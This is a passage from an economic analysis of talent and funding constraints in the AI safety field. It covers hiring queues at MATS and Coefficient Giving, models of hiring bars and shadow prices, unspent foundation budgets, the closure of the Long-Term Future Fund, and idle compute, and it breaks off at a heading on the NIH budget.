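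Whether higher pay attracts new people matters more. If all 515 people earn $200,000 and everyone's pay rises by a quarter, a supply elasticity of 1 means about 129 newcomers, each costing about $450,000 a year including the raises for existing staff. With an elasticity of 0.2, about 26 people come, at about $1.25 million each. If the newcomers would all have worked in AI safety anyway, the extra money buys higher pay and no extra research, as in Romer's equation with N fixed.

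When only one employer raises pay, it will fill posts, but perhaps with staff from other safety organisations. If two of every three recruits come from inside the field, the nonprofit that paid $1.75 million for one hire is paying $5.25 million for each person the field gains. University groups and government institutes that can't match the offer lose people, much as private firms did in Goolsbee's study. A move within the field can still be worthwhile if the new employer has better projects or more compute.

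I think higher pay would attract engineers fairly well. Goolsbee studied whole occupations, which can grow only by training new people or attracting them from abroad, but AI safety is a small part of a much larger market. The four AI companies that Glass.ai searched employ more than 11,000 people. Many do not do research, but 129 newcomers would be only about 1 percent of the total. Some employees would presumably move for $250,000 but not for $200,000, and each would add a whole person to the field.

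It is harder to get more mentors by raising pay. A researcher who can set a direction in AI safety has usually spent years on the subject and probably already works in it, so a higher salary mostly affects which safety employer she chooses. The field as a whole gains when higher pay keeps her from leaving for product work, or attracts a senior scientist from another field who can learn the subject quickly. A funder could check how often that happens by raising the pay for senior posts at a few grantees and recording where each new hire worked before and what she would have done otherwise.

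## What vacancies and rejected job applicants show

An employer who can't raise pay may have to leave posts empty, as the school systems in Folk's study did. Vacancies can therefore indicate a shortage that doesn't appear in pay. But some AI safety employers with vacancies have also turned away hundreds of applicants, and an account of the field's labour market has to explain both.

### When a vacancy points to a shortage

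Barnow and colleagues define a labour shortage as a lasting imbalance in which employers want more workers than are willing and available to work at the current pay and conditions. Economists look for shortages by measuring how long posts stay open, how many posts employers find hard to fill, and the number of vacancies per job seeker.

Open posts alone prove little, because a growing field always has some:

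open posts = posts opened per month × months needed to fill each one

Growth and turnover can produce a high vacancy rate without a shortage. Suppose a field of 1,500 people grows by 25 percent a year and loses 15 percent of its staff each year. It opens 600 posts a year, or 50 a month. If each takes three months to fill, 150 are open at any time, about 9 percent of all posts. That is higher than the 7.4 percent peak for the whole American economy in March 2022, when complaints of shortages were common, even though every post in this example is filled within three months. A long wait suggests a shortage only if posts with similar pay and requirements fill faster elsewhere or used to fill faster. Even then, the wait may be longer because the employer added two rounds of interviews.

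Counts of hard-to-fill posts rely on employers' own judgement, and the answers depend on who asks and how. In 2011, 74 percent of American manufacturers in a trade association's survey agreed that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly hurt their ability to expand or become more productive. Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver surveyed manufacturers in 2012 and 2013, and only 16 percent agreed that access to skilled workers was a major obstacle to financial success. Production workers' wages had not been rising either. Before counting a hard-to-fill post as evidence of a shortage, an analyst needs to know what it pays, who applied, and whether the work requires everything the employer asks for.

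Vacancies per job seeker is the most direct of these measures, though economists often report the inverse, unemployed people per vacancy. In the United States this averaged 2.1 from 2000 to 2023, but it was only 0.5 in most months between December 2021 and April 2023. The ratio is informative only if the job seekers could do the jobs. It also requires a count of people, and small fields usually have only counts of applications. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 20 places each, each programme accepts 2 percent of its applicants, but 10 percent of the people get a place.

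### Queues and empty places in 2026

In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* drew together three years of writing about hiring in AI safety. Zurek had been in the field for only four months, and she warns that most of the material comes from a few sources that publish a lot, chiefly grantmakers at Coefficient Giving and a training programme called MATS.

Fellowships give newcomers a project and usually a mentor, often for a few months. By Zurek's count, which she had not yet published, many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even so, she expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about as many people as the whole field probably employs. If the field grows by a quarter in a year, it adds perhaps 400 to 600 posts, so three to six fellows finish for each new post. The true number of candidates per opening is lower, because some people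 attend more than one programme, some return to their degrees, and some posts open when staff leave.

Many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. Zurek identified 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, and at least a few of them left places empty although most had plenty of applicants. She suggests that they couldn't find enough people who met their basic requirements. Some governance jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a home in Washington or Brussels. People who can't meet those conditions add to the number of applicants but can't be hired.

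MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Of these, 804 reached the last stage, in which mentors choose, and 189 were ranked by at least one mentor. MATS made offers to 126 of these 189, or 5.7 percent of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The page is unsigned and seems to be part of a working analysis that MATS produced with the help of AI, so its figures may be provisional.

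Generalist jobs, such as running an organisation's operations or recruiting people into the field, seem to attract fewer suitable applicants. Zurek reports from anecdotes that these posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Her unpublished interviews with five senior operations professionals, together with other unpublished data, suggest that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially hard to find. Employers want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but most of the committed people they find are junior, and most of the senior people aren't committed. Without a head of operations, an organisation may have to delay filling several research posts because nobody else can manage the growth, though five interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

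Zurek also claimed that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the field. When a commenter questioned this, she explained that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no shared job titles and no community of their own. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that the environmental movement has done this kind of work for more than a century and that the Sierra Club has chapters in every American state, so perhaps employers are looking in the wrong places. On either view, employers may need better ways to search more than they need new training programmes.

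### Interviews about the scarcity of mentors

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance come from few people. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and he doesn't report how many of the 23 gave each answer.

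His main finding is that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore become "hyper-selective" and hire people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with a candidate, because a bad hire would use up time they can't spare. AI tools may be making this worse. Interviewees thought experienced engineers get more out of these tools, while juniors often accept badly designed code. They also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

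The finding is plausible, but MATS has a stake in it, since it trains juniors, places them with employers and asks donors to pay for this. The interviews also showed that some larger organisations had enough supervisors to take more people but were held back by internal limits on headcount, so another mentor would not help them hire.

*MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that 87 researchers applied to mentor in the winter 2024–25 cohort and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS expected to take 80 fellows. Some of the applicants were presumably not good enough, since MATS asked twelve advisers to rate them and generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. Mentoring a fellow for a few months is also less demanding than managing an employee for years, and MATS does much of the selection and pays the fellow. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the field has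 some supervision that employers don't use, perhaps because many researchers willing to mentor have no authority to hire.

### Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was recruiting for more than ten posts under the title *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). On 13 May lukeprog, who leads one of its AI teams, wrote that it had extended the deadline to 24 May because of "insufficient applications". He added that it routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one.

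On 25 June an anonymous commenter under the post reproduced the rejection email for the same round, in which Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500 applications. That is about 150 per job if there were ten jobs. The commenter concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. This comment is the only source for the number of applications.

Both statements could be true. Many of the applications may have arrived in the last eleven days, or after the post drew attention to the round. Coefficient Giving may also have had many applications but too few suitable ones. It said in the email that successful candidates tended to have some earlier involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, strong ideas for projects to fund, and a good short written assignment. Few of the 1,500 applicants may have had all three.

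Candidates could not easily have worked out beforehand whom Coefficient Giving wanted. The blogger Scott Alexander had understood from Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, that the job needed about six years' experience. lukeprog disagreed, naming four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies who had quickly moved a lot of money. Hazell then said Alexander had misread him. Another commenter pointed out that all four hires had been to Harvard or Oxford, which a new graduate from elsewhere would want to know before applying.

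### Why posts and queues coexist

An employer gains from hiring a candidate when

v > κ·w + λ·h

Here v is the value of the candidate's work, w is her pay, and h is the hours of managers' time she needs. κ and λ are the shadow prices of a dollar and of an hour of a manager's time. A post can stay empty while hundreds apply because v is low for almost all of them, because λ·h is high, or because the employer rejects people who satisfy the inequality.

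**Applicants differ greatly in ability.** If only a few people can do the work well, having more applicants hardly matters. In Kremer's O-ring model, one weak worker lowers the value of what the others do, so v can be negative. A grantmaker who backs a harmful project can also do more damage than leaving the post empty.

Ability certainly varies, but employers find it hard to see. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The information in the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, with only 55 to 67 fellows in each. The page summarises this as less than 25 percent, but two of the three figures are higher. A coding test predicted the ratings less well. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*,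 an admitted applicant had scored higher than a rejected one in 70 to 78 percent of random pairs, but among the fellows the correlation between the test and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. In its overview of the analysis, MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

These figures understate how useful applications are, because MATS could rate only the people it admitted. Someone who was admitted despite a poor coding score was probably strong in other ways, which hides any link between the test and good work. The link might have been clear if MATS had admitted people at random.

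Even a fairly good selection process misses many of the best applicants when few get in. Suppose 2,200 people compete for 110 places, their application scores and true ability both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. Only about 27 of the 110 best applicants then get a place. With a correlation of 0.7, about 43 do. Many rejected applicants would have been excellent, though most would not, and the employer can't tell from the applications which are which.

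The main explanation in Teichman's interviews is that managers have no time to train anyone, and lukeprog gives it too. He says Coefficient Giving can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

How well this works depends on what the manager would otherwise do. Suppose a senior grantmaker awards $100 million in a year of 2,000 hours, or $50,000 an hour. A new hire who takes up 200 of those hours and awards $10 million adds nothing in the first year, because the manager could have awarded the same sum herself. But lukeprog expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. That leaves a gain of $20 million, and the hire should need less help in the second year. On these numbers, managers' time justifies rejecting people who would be much less productive than the usual hire, but not the runner-up who is nearly as good. (The sums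 ignore the quality of the grants, which might matter more.)

Commenters asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't hire more managers. It was looking for senior generalists in the same round, but they are the hardest people to find, and a junior takes years to become one. The field could train more of them than it does. But an organisation that spends a year training a junior bears the whole cost, and loses much of the benefit if she leaves for a better-paid job. Each employer therefore has less reason to train people than the field as a whole does, and would rather hire people trained elsewhere.

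**The hiring bar is too high.** When asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't make an offer to the runner-up, lukeprog replied that it sometimes does, but it has a high bar for "fit for the role" and does not hire below it. He said there were several reasons and named one, that managers' time is scarce.

A high bar can be sensible when employers can't judge strangers well. Suppose a good hire is worth G and a bad one costs C, including the time spent managing and replacing her. An employer who thinks a candidate has a probability p of being good should hire her if

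p > C ÷ (G + C)

If a bad hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good, p, the probability that the applicant would be good, has to exceed two-thirds. A stranger's written application will rarely make an employer that sure, but a trusted colleague's recommendation might. So posts can stay empty even though many of the rejected applicants would have been good. The remedy is better information about applicants, because lowering the bar would bring in more bad hires.

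Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. Others thought even three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

Employers set the hiring bar too high if they overestimate C or overlook the loss from leaving a post empty. Both mistakes are easy to make because bad hires are more visible than good applicants who were never hired.

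Certain observations would help to separate the three explanations.

| What an analyst could observe | Ability varies greatly | Managers have no time | The bar is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses who find similar work elsewhere | They do clearly worse than the people hired | They do well where somebody trains them, and badly elsewhere | They do about as well as the people hired |
| An organisation gains an experienced manager | It still leaves junior posts empty | It hires more juniors from the same queue | It still leaves junior posts empty |
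| Rejected applicants get a paid trial | Few do acceptable work, even with close supervision | Many do, with close supervision | Many do, with ordinary supervision |

The empty fellowship places count somewhat against the second explanation. If a programme has room for another fellow because a mentor has already offered the time, then mentors' time isn't what is scarce. Zurek doesn't say how programmes measure their capacity, though, and some may count desks or money instead.

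There is also weak evidence about whether admission standards have changed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives mentors' average ratings of fellows in four cohorts, all between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Changes in how MATS selected people made no obvious difference. The page calls the ratings remarkably stable, but the share of fellows rated 8 or higher varied between 22 and 40 percent, and mentors may use the scale differently. A commenter on the forum post *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that the last person admitted was about as strong as two years earlier, because programmes had grown along with demand. Pivotal, one such fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If the commenter's guess is right, programmes can expand considerably before they run out of people as good as those they already admit.

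Tracking applicants who were nearly accepted would give better evidence, and organisations can often identify them. In autumn 2026 *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. It divides rejected applicants into people who would have fitted if there had been more places, people who need more training, long shots, and people who applied to the wrong kind of programme. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, and Horizon invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington. The letters don't show how many people fall into each group, but the organisations that send them could count. They could also find out what the near misses were doing two years later. MATS could begin with the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list.

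### The applicants' complaint

An anonymous applicant commenting on lukeprog's post called the hiring process humiliating. The applicant wrote that organisations announce that the field is short of people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then explain that too many applied. In the applicant's view, an organisation that rejects even one qualified person while a supposedly critical post stays empty is not short of talent but "just playing status games". The applicant suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline only to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, and guessed that at least ten qualified people applied for each post.

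No evidence supports the suspicion about the deadline, and an organisation that keeps falling short of its hiring plans has an obvious reason to want more candidates. The figure of ten qualified people per post is a guess, and one qualified person doesn't disprove a shortage if the employer can't identify her. The rest of the complaint is stronger, because an employer who invites everybody to apply gets a larger pool to choose from, while the applicants spend hours applying.

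yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded those hours. The application to MATS took 22 of them and did not lead to an offer. The general form took four hours and the questions set by individual mentors took 13, with a coding test and a work test on top. If those times were typical of the summer 2026 round, the 2,203 people who filled in the general form and the 804 who went on to apply to mentors spent about 19,000 hours between them, nearly ten years of full-time work. Some of that is useful practice, and applicants can reuse their answers for other programmes.

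Alexander wrote that he no longer urges suitable friends to apply when organisations say they need people, because the organisations turn out to want somebody else. If capable people stop applying, the pool of applicants gets weaker, and employers will conclude that talent is scarce even though those people are available.

Employers could address this with little effort by stating the experience they actually require and keeping the first stage short. Coefficient Giving could also publish how many of the 1,500 reached the final stage, how many it judged good enough, how many turned down an offer, and how many posts it left empty. If dozens were good enough and it still left posts empty, a shortage of managers' time would be the most likely cause. If only a handful were, the next step would be to check how it judged the others.

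## What unspent budgets show

Unfilled jobs at a foundation can leave part of its budget unspent, and a larger budget then seems to be worth nothing. At an optimum, a limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero (complementary slackness). If a foundation set aside $100 million for AI safety this year and awarded $80 million, the $100 million limit did not bind, so another dollar would have added nothing. A donor who accepts this should look for some other input to supply.

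The rule is a theorem, but a foundation's accounts rarely fit the theorem's assumptions. The foundation may expect better uses for the money later, or may have already promised it. It may also have too few staff to assess more grants, in which case another dollar in its account adds nothing this year, even though researchers elsewhere may still be short of money.

### Money saved for later

Suppose a foundation has B dollars and two years in which to spend them. It spends x₁ this year, earns interest at rate i on the rest, and spends x₂ next year. Two limits apply:

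x₁ ≤ B, with multiplier ν

x₂ ≤ (1 + i)(B − x₁), with multiplier κ

At the best plan,

value of the last dollar spent this year = ν + (1 + i)κ

value of the last dollar spent next year = κ

If the foundation ends this year with money left over, the first limit is not binding and ν is zero. But ν measures only what the foundation would gain by borrowing to spend more this year. One more dollar of B loosens both limits, so it is worth ν + (1 + i)κ, which is still above zero. If interest is 5 percent and the last million spent next year will add 2 units of output, another million today adds 2.1 units, regardless of how much the foundation leaves unspent this year.

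In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere and Trammell (2021) work out how a social movement can best use its money and members over an unlimited future. They had in mind effective altruism, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Each year the movement divides its money between direct work (such as providing malaria nets), recruitment and saving, and its members divide their time between direct work and recruitment. In one version, the movement can also hire outsiders, and members can take ordinary jobs and donate their pay, which the movement calls earning to give.

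Leaving out scale factors and the growth of labour productivity, both production functions take the CES form:

direct work = [a·K₁^s + (1−a)·L₁^s]^(1/s)

recruits = [b·K₂^q + (1−b)·L₂^q]^(λ/q)

K₁ and L₁ are the money and members in direct work, and K₂ and L₂ are the money and members in recruitment. The exponents s and q have the same role as r in the earlier formula, while here r is the return on saved money. In the recruitment function, q is below zero, so money and recruiters are complements. λ is below 1, so doubling both less than doubles the number of recruits. A fixed share of members leaves each year.

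The main result holds for a movement that is "patient", which means that

δ < r − γη

Here δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future. It includes the yearly risk that the movement loses its money, drifts from its aims or meets a catastrophe. γ is the growth rate of labour productivity, and η measures how fast the benefit of extra direct work falls. With a return of 5 percent, productivity growth of 2 percent and an η of 1, a movement is patient if its δ is below 3 percent.

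A patient movement's money keeps growing, but its membership levels off. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of the members recruit, and that with all the money they could use, ℓ recruiters bring in 10·√ℓ people a year. If 5 percent of members leave each year, membership stops growing at 10,000, where 2,500 recruiters bring in 500 people a year and 500 leave. More money can't raise this limit. Spending on both direct work and recruitment keeps rising, but at different rates, so eventually nearly all of it goes to whichever activity lets money replace labour more efficiently.

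A movement on this path always has unspent money, and that money always has a positive shadow price. People also become ever scarcer relative to money, so a new member gains value relative to a new dollar. Trammell had argued on a podcast in March 2020 that the ratio of money to people would just fluctuate, which made it worthwhile to earn and save for the next time money was scarce. He changed his mind because of the model. Sempere and Trammell now think it plausible that earning to give has lost value relative to direct work and will keep losing it.

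The ceiling on membership depends on the recruitment function, as Sempere acknowledged in the comments. If money could always buy another recruit, the movement could grow forever. Another commenter noted that the model accounts for members leaving but not for donors changing their minds and withdrawing their money. The reply was that losing this money amounts to a lower return on savings, which makes a real movement more likely to count as impatient.

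In AI safety, δ is probably too high to justify patience in the example above. Somebody who expects a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year has a δ of at least 5 percent. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending now reduces the risk, which is the purpose of AI safety grants.

Models of how fast funders should spend on AI safety give a wide range of answers. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders together should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. It puts actual spending at 3 percent at most. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Under the model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, funders should invest everything and spend nothing on research while AGI is very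 unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spend about 3 percent a year as its likely date approaches. A companion post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, finds that the best rate stays at or below 5 percent even if AGI is expected soon.

Funders with $20 billion between them would still have $19 billion after a year of spending at 5 percent, and $13 billion after a year at 35 percent. The size of a balance therefore shows little about whether the field could use more money this year. Comparing what a funder spent with what it planned to spend is more informative, because a funder that is saving deliberately meets its plan, while one with too few staff falls short.

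### Money already promised

A foundation that makes multi-year grants holds money it has already promised. Suppose it awards $30 million a year in three-year grants and pays a third at once and a third on each of the next two anniversaries. Just after this year's awards, it owes $20 million on them and $10 million on last year's. If it has $30 million in the bank, it has nothing left to give, and another dollar might be worth a great deal.

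If Coefficient Giving pays its three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI in equal yearly parts, about $45 million stays in the donor's account after the first payment. An analyst should subtract money already promised from a funder's balance before drawing conclusions from it.

An organisation can also seem short of money when a funder has approved a large grant but outsiders haven't heard about it yet. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who posts as lukeprog, suggested this might be why Scott Alexander thought certain organisations could use more money.

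### The dispute of May 2026

Their disagreement was about money that a funder has not promised and does not want to save. lukeprog expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone. He wrote that dozens of other philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments. Spending most of this money depended on very few people who could find and check opportunities. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

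Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He called the list a proof of concept that he hadn't thought through. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people (sometimes including him) to assess applications for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

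lukeprog would not discuss the five by name, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires may still have a gap in its budget:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone but Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving's current bar requires.
- It became able to use more only recently, and Coefficient Giving can't afford to check every grantee's new claims every few months.
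- It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to look at it soon.

Only the last two reasons concern staff time. If the first reason explains the gap, money from other donors has a high shadow price even while Coefficient Giving's own money goes unspent. The second reason fits poorly with the complaint about idle money. If the money would otherwise wait a year, a grant below the bar is still worth making unless next year's grants will be better. Coefficient Giving may well expect better grants next year, but then it is choosing to hold some of its money.

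Alexander's list is weaker than it looks for a different reason. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five organisations, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he meant. Even if he was right about all five, they would take $50 million, a twentieth of the year's expected total. On lukeprog's estimate of at least $30 million per new grantmaker, that is less than two grantmakers' work.

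According to lukeprog, Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees generously, and those groups probably had gaps of the four kinds he had listed. In some cases he knew something that made him doubt the grant. As far as he knew, the fund only responded to applications, whereas much of the new staff's time at Coefficient Giving would go to deciding which projects the field lacked, designing them and finding founders. That work takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications.

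### How many grantmakers a field needs

Marcus Abramovitch tried to settle the question by estimating each grantmaker's workload. He divided his estimate of 1,400 people in AI safety by about 50 full-time grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. Using the chatbot Claude's estimate that a typical organisation has about ten people, he calculated that each grantmaker would have about three organisations to look after. Renewals should also take less work than first grants.

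The ratio falls further without the people who need no grantmaker. The corrected total of nearly 1,400 includes the 373 people Glass.ai found at four AI companies and the 125 McAleese counted at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Excluding them leaves about 870 people, or 17 per grantmaker. Abramovitch also suspected that there were more than 50 grantmakers. The six funders in the earlier table have 103 people working on AI safety, although some of them are presumably not grantmakers.

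A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, replied that this ratio isn't very informative. The grantmaker thought it better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them, because a large part of the job is bringing new people in. Some renewals go through quickly, but grantmakers also advise grantees on strategy and help them hire. One of them had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of the most pressing problems in information security, which led to new programmes.

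Abramovitch agreed that bringing people in takes longer, but he was not convinced, because he thought almost anybody on Earth could count as a potential worker. If there were one grantmaker per worker, he said, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do research instead. He thought the reply's claim that Coefficient Giving finds it harder to create or assess opportunities than to send money to them could equally mean that the field has plenty of money and that some grantmakers should start projects.

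Another commenter thought the ratio was low compared with fields such as space technology, where applications run to 75 pages and need specialists to judge them. Funders in those fields commonly pay outside reviewers for part of their time. Coefficient Giving could do the same, though few AI specialists both know the work and have no stake in it.

Funders can also save staff time by checking each grant less thoroughly. A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this before hiring more people. Julian Hazell, the former grantmaker there, answered in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders as a whole were already asking for less rigour than a year earlier. One reason for caution is Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI, which one commenter thought looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

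### The missing production function

In July Aaron Scher asked what would count as evidence that a field is short of grantmakers. He classified fields by whether they have many strong applicants and whether they have a lot of money, and thought AI safety had a lot of money but few strong applicants. In such a field, additional grantmakers would have few strong applications to review, so their value depends on whether they can create good projects themselves. Scher expected this to be very hard, because most attempts to build a field are. He suggested that Coefficient Giving might have an internal production function relating applicants, money and grantmakers to impact. Without one, he wrote, people should be sceptical, since almost everyone thinks they need more capacity.

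A rough version shows what such a function would have to contain. Let A be the dollar value of strong applications in a year and p the value of applications one grantmaker can assess. A grantmaker who searches for founders instead creates c dollars' worth of grants. If the funder has G grantmakers, which is more than the applications need, and enough money,

grants = A + c·(G − A/p)

Suppose strong applications total $600 million (A), and each grantmaker can either handle $50 million of them (p) or add $10 million in grants by searching for founders (c). These figures are invented. With 50 grantmakers, 12 handle all the applications and the other 38 search for founders, for a total of $980 million in grants. That averages about $20 million per grantmaker, but a 51st would add only $10 million. If searching for founders rarely works, c is close to zero, and the 51st person would do more good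 as a researcher. If strong applications instead totaled $3 billion, 50 grantmakers couldn't get through them all, and another would add $50 million.

Abramovitch's ratio helps to show whether the field has enough people to handle A, but it doesn't measure c. lukeprog's forecast of more than $30 million per new grantmaker is partly a forecast of c, because he expects the new staff to spend much of their time on strategy and founder searches. He reports strong success with such searches so far but gives no figures. His more persuasive evidence is that Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for founder searches, although it would rather have run both. It gave up applications to save staff time, much as a group with too few mentors might turn juniors away.

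lukeprog also admits that founders are scarce, and replies that more staff time finds more of them. Coefficient Giving has since tried a cheaper method as well. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* invites founders to come forward under the name Project Tailwind and points them to a list of projects it wants somebody to start. If enough good founders answer, each grantmaker will create more grants and the funder will need fewer of them. Coefficient Giving could test this by recording the staff hours each new organisation took, and by comparing its results after two years with those of organisations that applied in the usual way.

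Even if lukeprog is right about c, a grantmaker who awards $30 million hasn't necessarily added $30 million of research. If next year's staff could clear the backlog, she only moves the money a year earlier. That might matter a lot if transformative AI arrives soon, but it is worth less than adding the whole sum. If the staff never catch up, she adds the full $30 million.

### A fund that closed with money left

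The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder, gave up its remaining money at the end of summer 2026. It began in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, and mostly made small grants to early-stage people and projects. Effective Altruism Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), a fund manager announced that he and his colleagues were stepping back.

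The fund still had applicants. The fund manager, speaking for himself, wrote that he and the others had work that seemed more useful than direct grantmaking. He also thought that full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with running organisations, and so find it hard to recognise promising ideas that others overlook. The fund had always relied on people who spent a small part of their time making grants. Many of the grants he liked best, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal work and risk for the Centre, and he found himself choosing grants to suit its procedures.

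He also disagreed with lukeprog's view that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions well. He gave more weight to the community's ability to notice important considerations early and act on them. His own fund suggests another obstacle, the fixed cost of each grant. In July, Jay K, replying to Scher under lukeprog's post, argued that legal risk and operating costs rise with the number of grants and hardly depend on their size. Spending $1 billion in $50,000 grants would take 20,000 grants.

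The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give three-quarters of this, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects. Most of that goes through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, started so that several funders could share evaluators. The platform's first round was expected to award $15 million to $25 million. The remaining $0.9 million, approximately, went to the fund's successor as its first budget.

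The closing fund had planned to spend its remaining $3.7 million, so the balance was not surplus money. In an earlier appeal, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Effective Altruism Funds had sought $2.7 million to cover the fund for six months. At that rate, the final balance would have lasted about eight months. The fund ran short of its managers' time, and they passed its money on to people who had time.

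Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened on 11 August 2026. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lowe Lundin (2026) bets that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon and that the field has too few organisations to use it. The fund is raising money anyway, because Lundin believes there are enough opportunities to use several times its first budget. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. The fund's need for money is consistent with Coefficient Giving having money unspent, because one funder's money doesn't help applicants whom only another funder has time to consider.

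Donors who relied on small funds are losing a second one. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, had allocated its own fund in this area since 2023 on the advice of only these two funds.

### Idle compute

Idle compute is better evidence of a low shadow price than idle money is, because nobody can save an unused hour on a rented processor for next year. A safety group that leaves a third of its reserved hours idle can't be saving them for better experiments, unless it holds credits that stay valid for a long time. The group may still be short of compute at certain times, for instance if every project needs the same processors in the month before a conference deadline, or it may lack people to design the experiments.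 In either case, more hours spread over the year would add little.

Idle compute is stronger evidence that a field has enough compute than a queue is that it has too little. If a programme offers free processor time and applicants ask for three times what it has, some want hours they would never pay for, and some have sent the same request to several programmes. An analyst would learn more from what the rejected applicants did next. Those who rented the same hours from a cloud company valued them at the market price or more. Those who dropped the experiment either valued the hours less or had no money to pay for them, and a grant would help only the ones without money.

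Most small groups that are short of compute could fix this with more money, because they can rent processors at the going rate. But grant money cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models, which some experiments need.

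## What rejected grant applications show

A funder that has spent its whole budget has usually turned down some projects it liked, and with more money it would have funded the best of them next. Rejected applications can therefore show how much good more money would do, which the funder's bank balance can't show.

Suppose a funder has a budget of B and believes that project i would cost cᵢ and produce research worth vᵢ. To get the most from B, it ranks the projects by value per dollar and works down the list until the money runs out. If each project is small compared with the budget, this amounts to a simple rule:

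fund project i if vᵢ ÷ cᵢ ≥ κ

Here κ is the funding bar, the lowest value per dollar the funder will accept. It is also the shadow price of the funder's money, because an extra dollar would go to a project just below the bar, worth almost exactly κ per dollar. A funder that can't tell good research from bad still has a bar, but that bar doesn't measure what money is worth to the field.

The success rate, the share of applications a funder accepts, doesn't measure the value of extra funding, though people often look at it instead. Suppose two funders each receive 100 applications for $100,000 each and can fund ten. At the first, the tenth-best project is worth 10 units, and each project after it is worth 0.1 less than the one before. At the second, the tenth-best is also worth 10 units, but the eleventh is worth only 2. Both funders have a success rate of 10 percent, but another $1 million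 would add about 95 units at the first and at most 20 at the second.

The first funder could also absorb far more money. An extra $1 million lowers its bar by only a tenth, because many good projects lie just below it. The second funder's bar falls by four-fifths with the next grant.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

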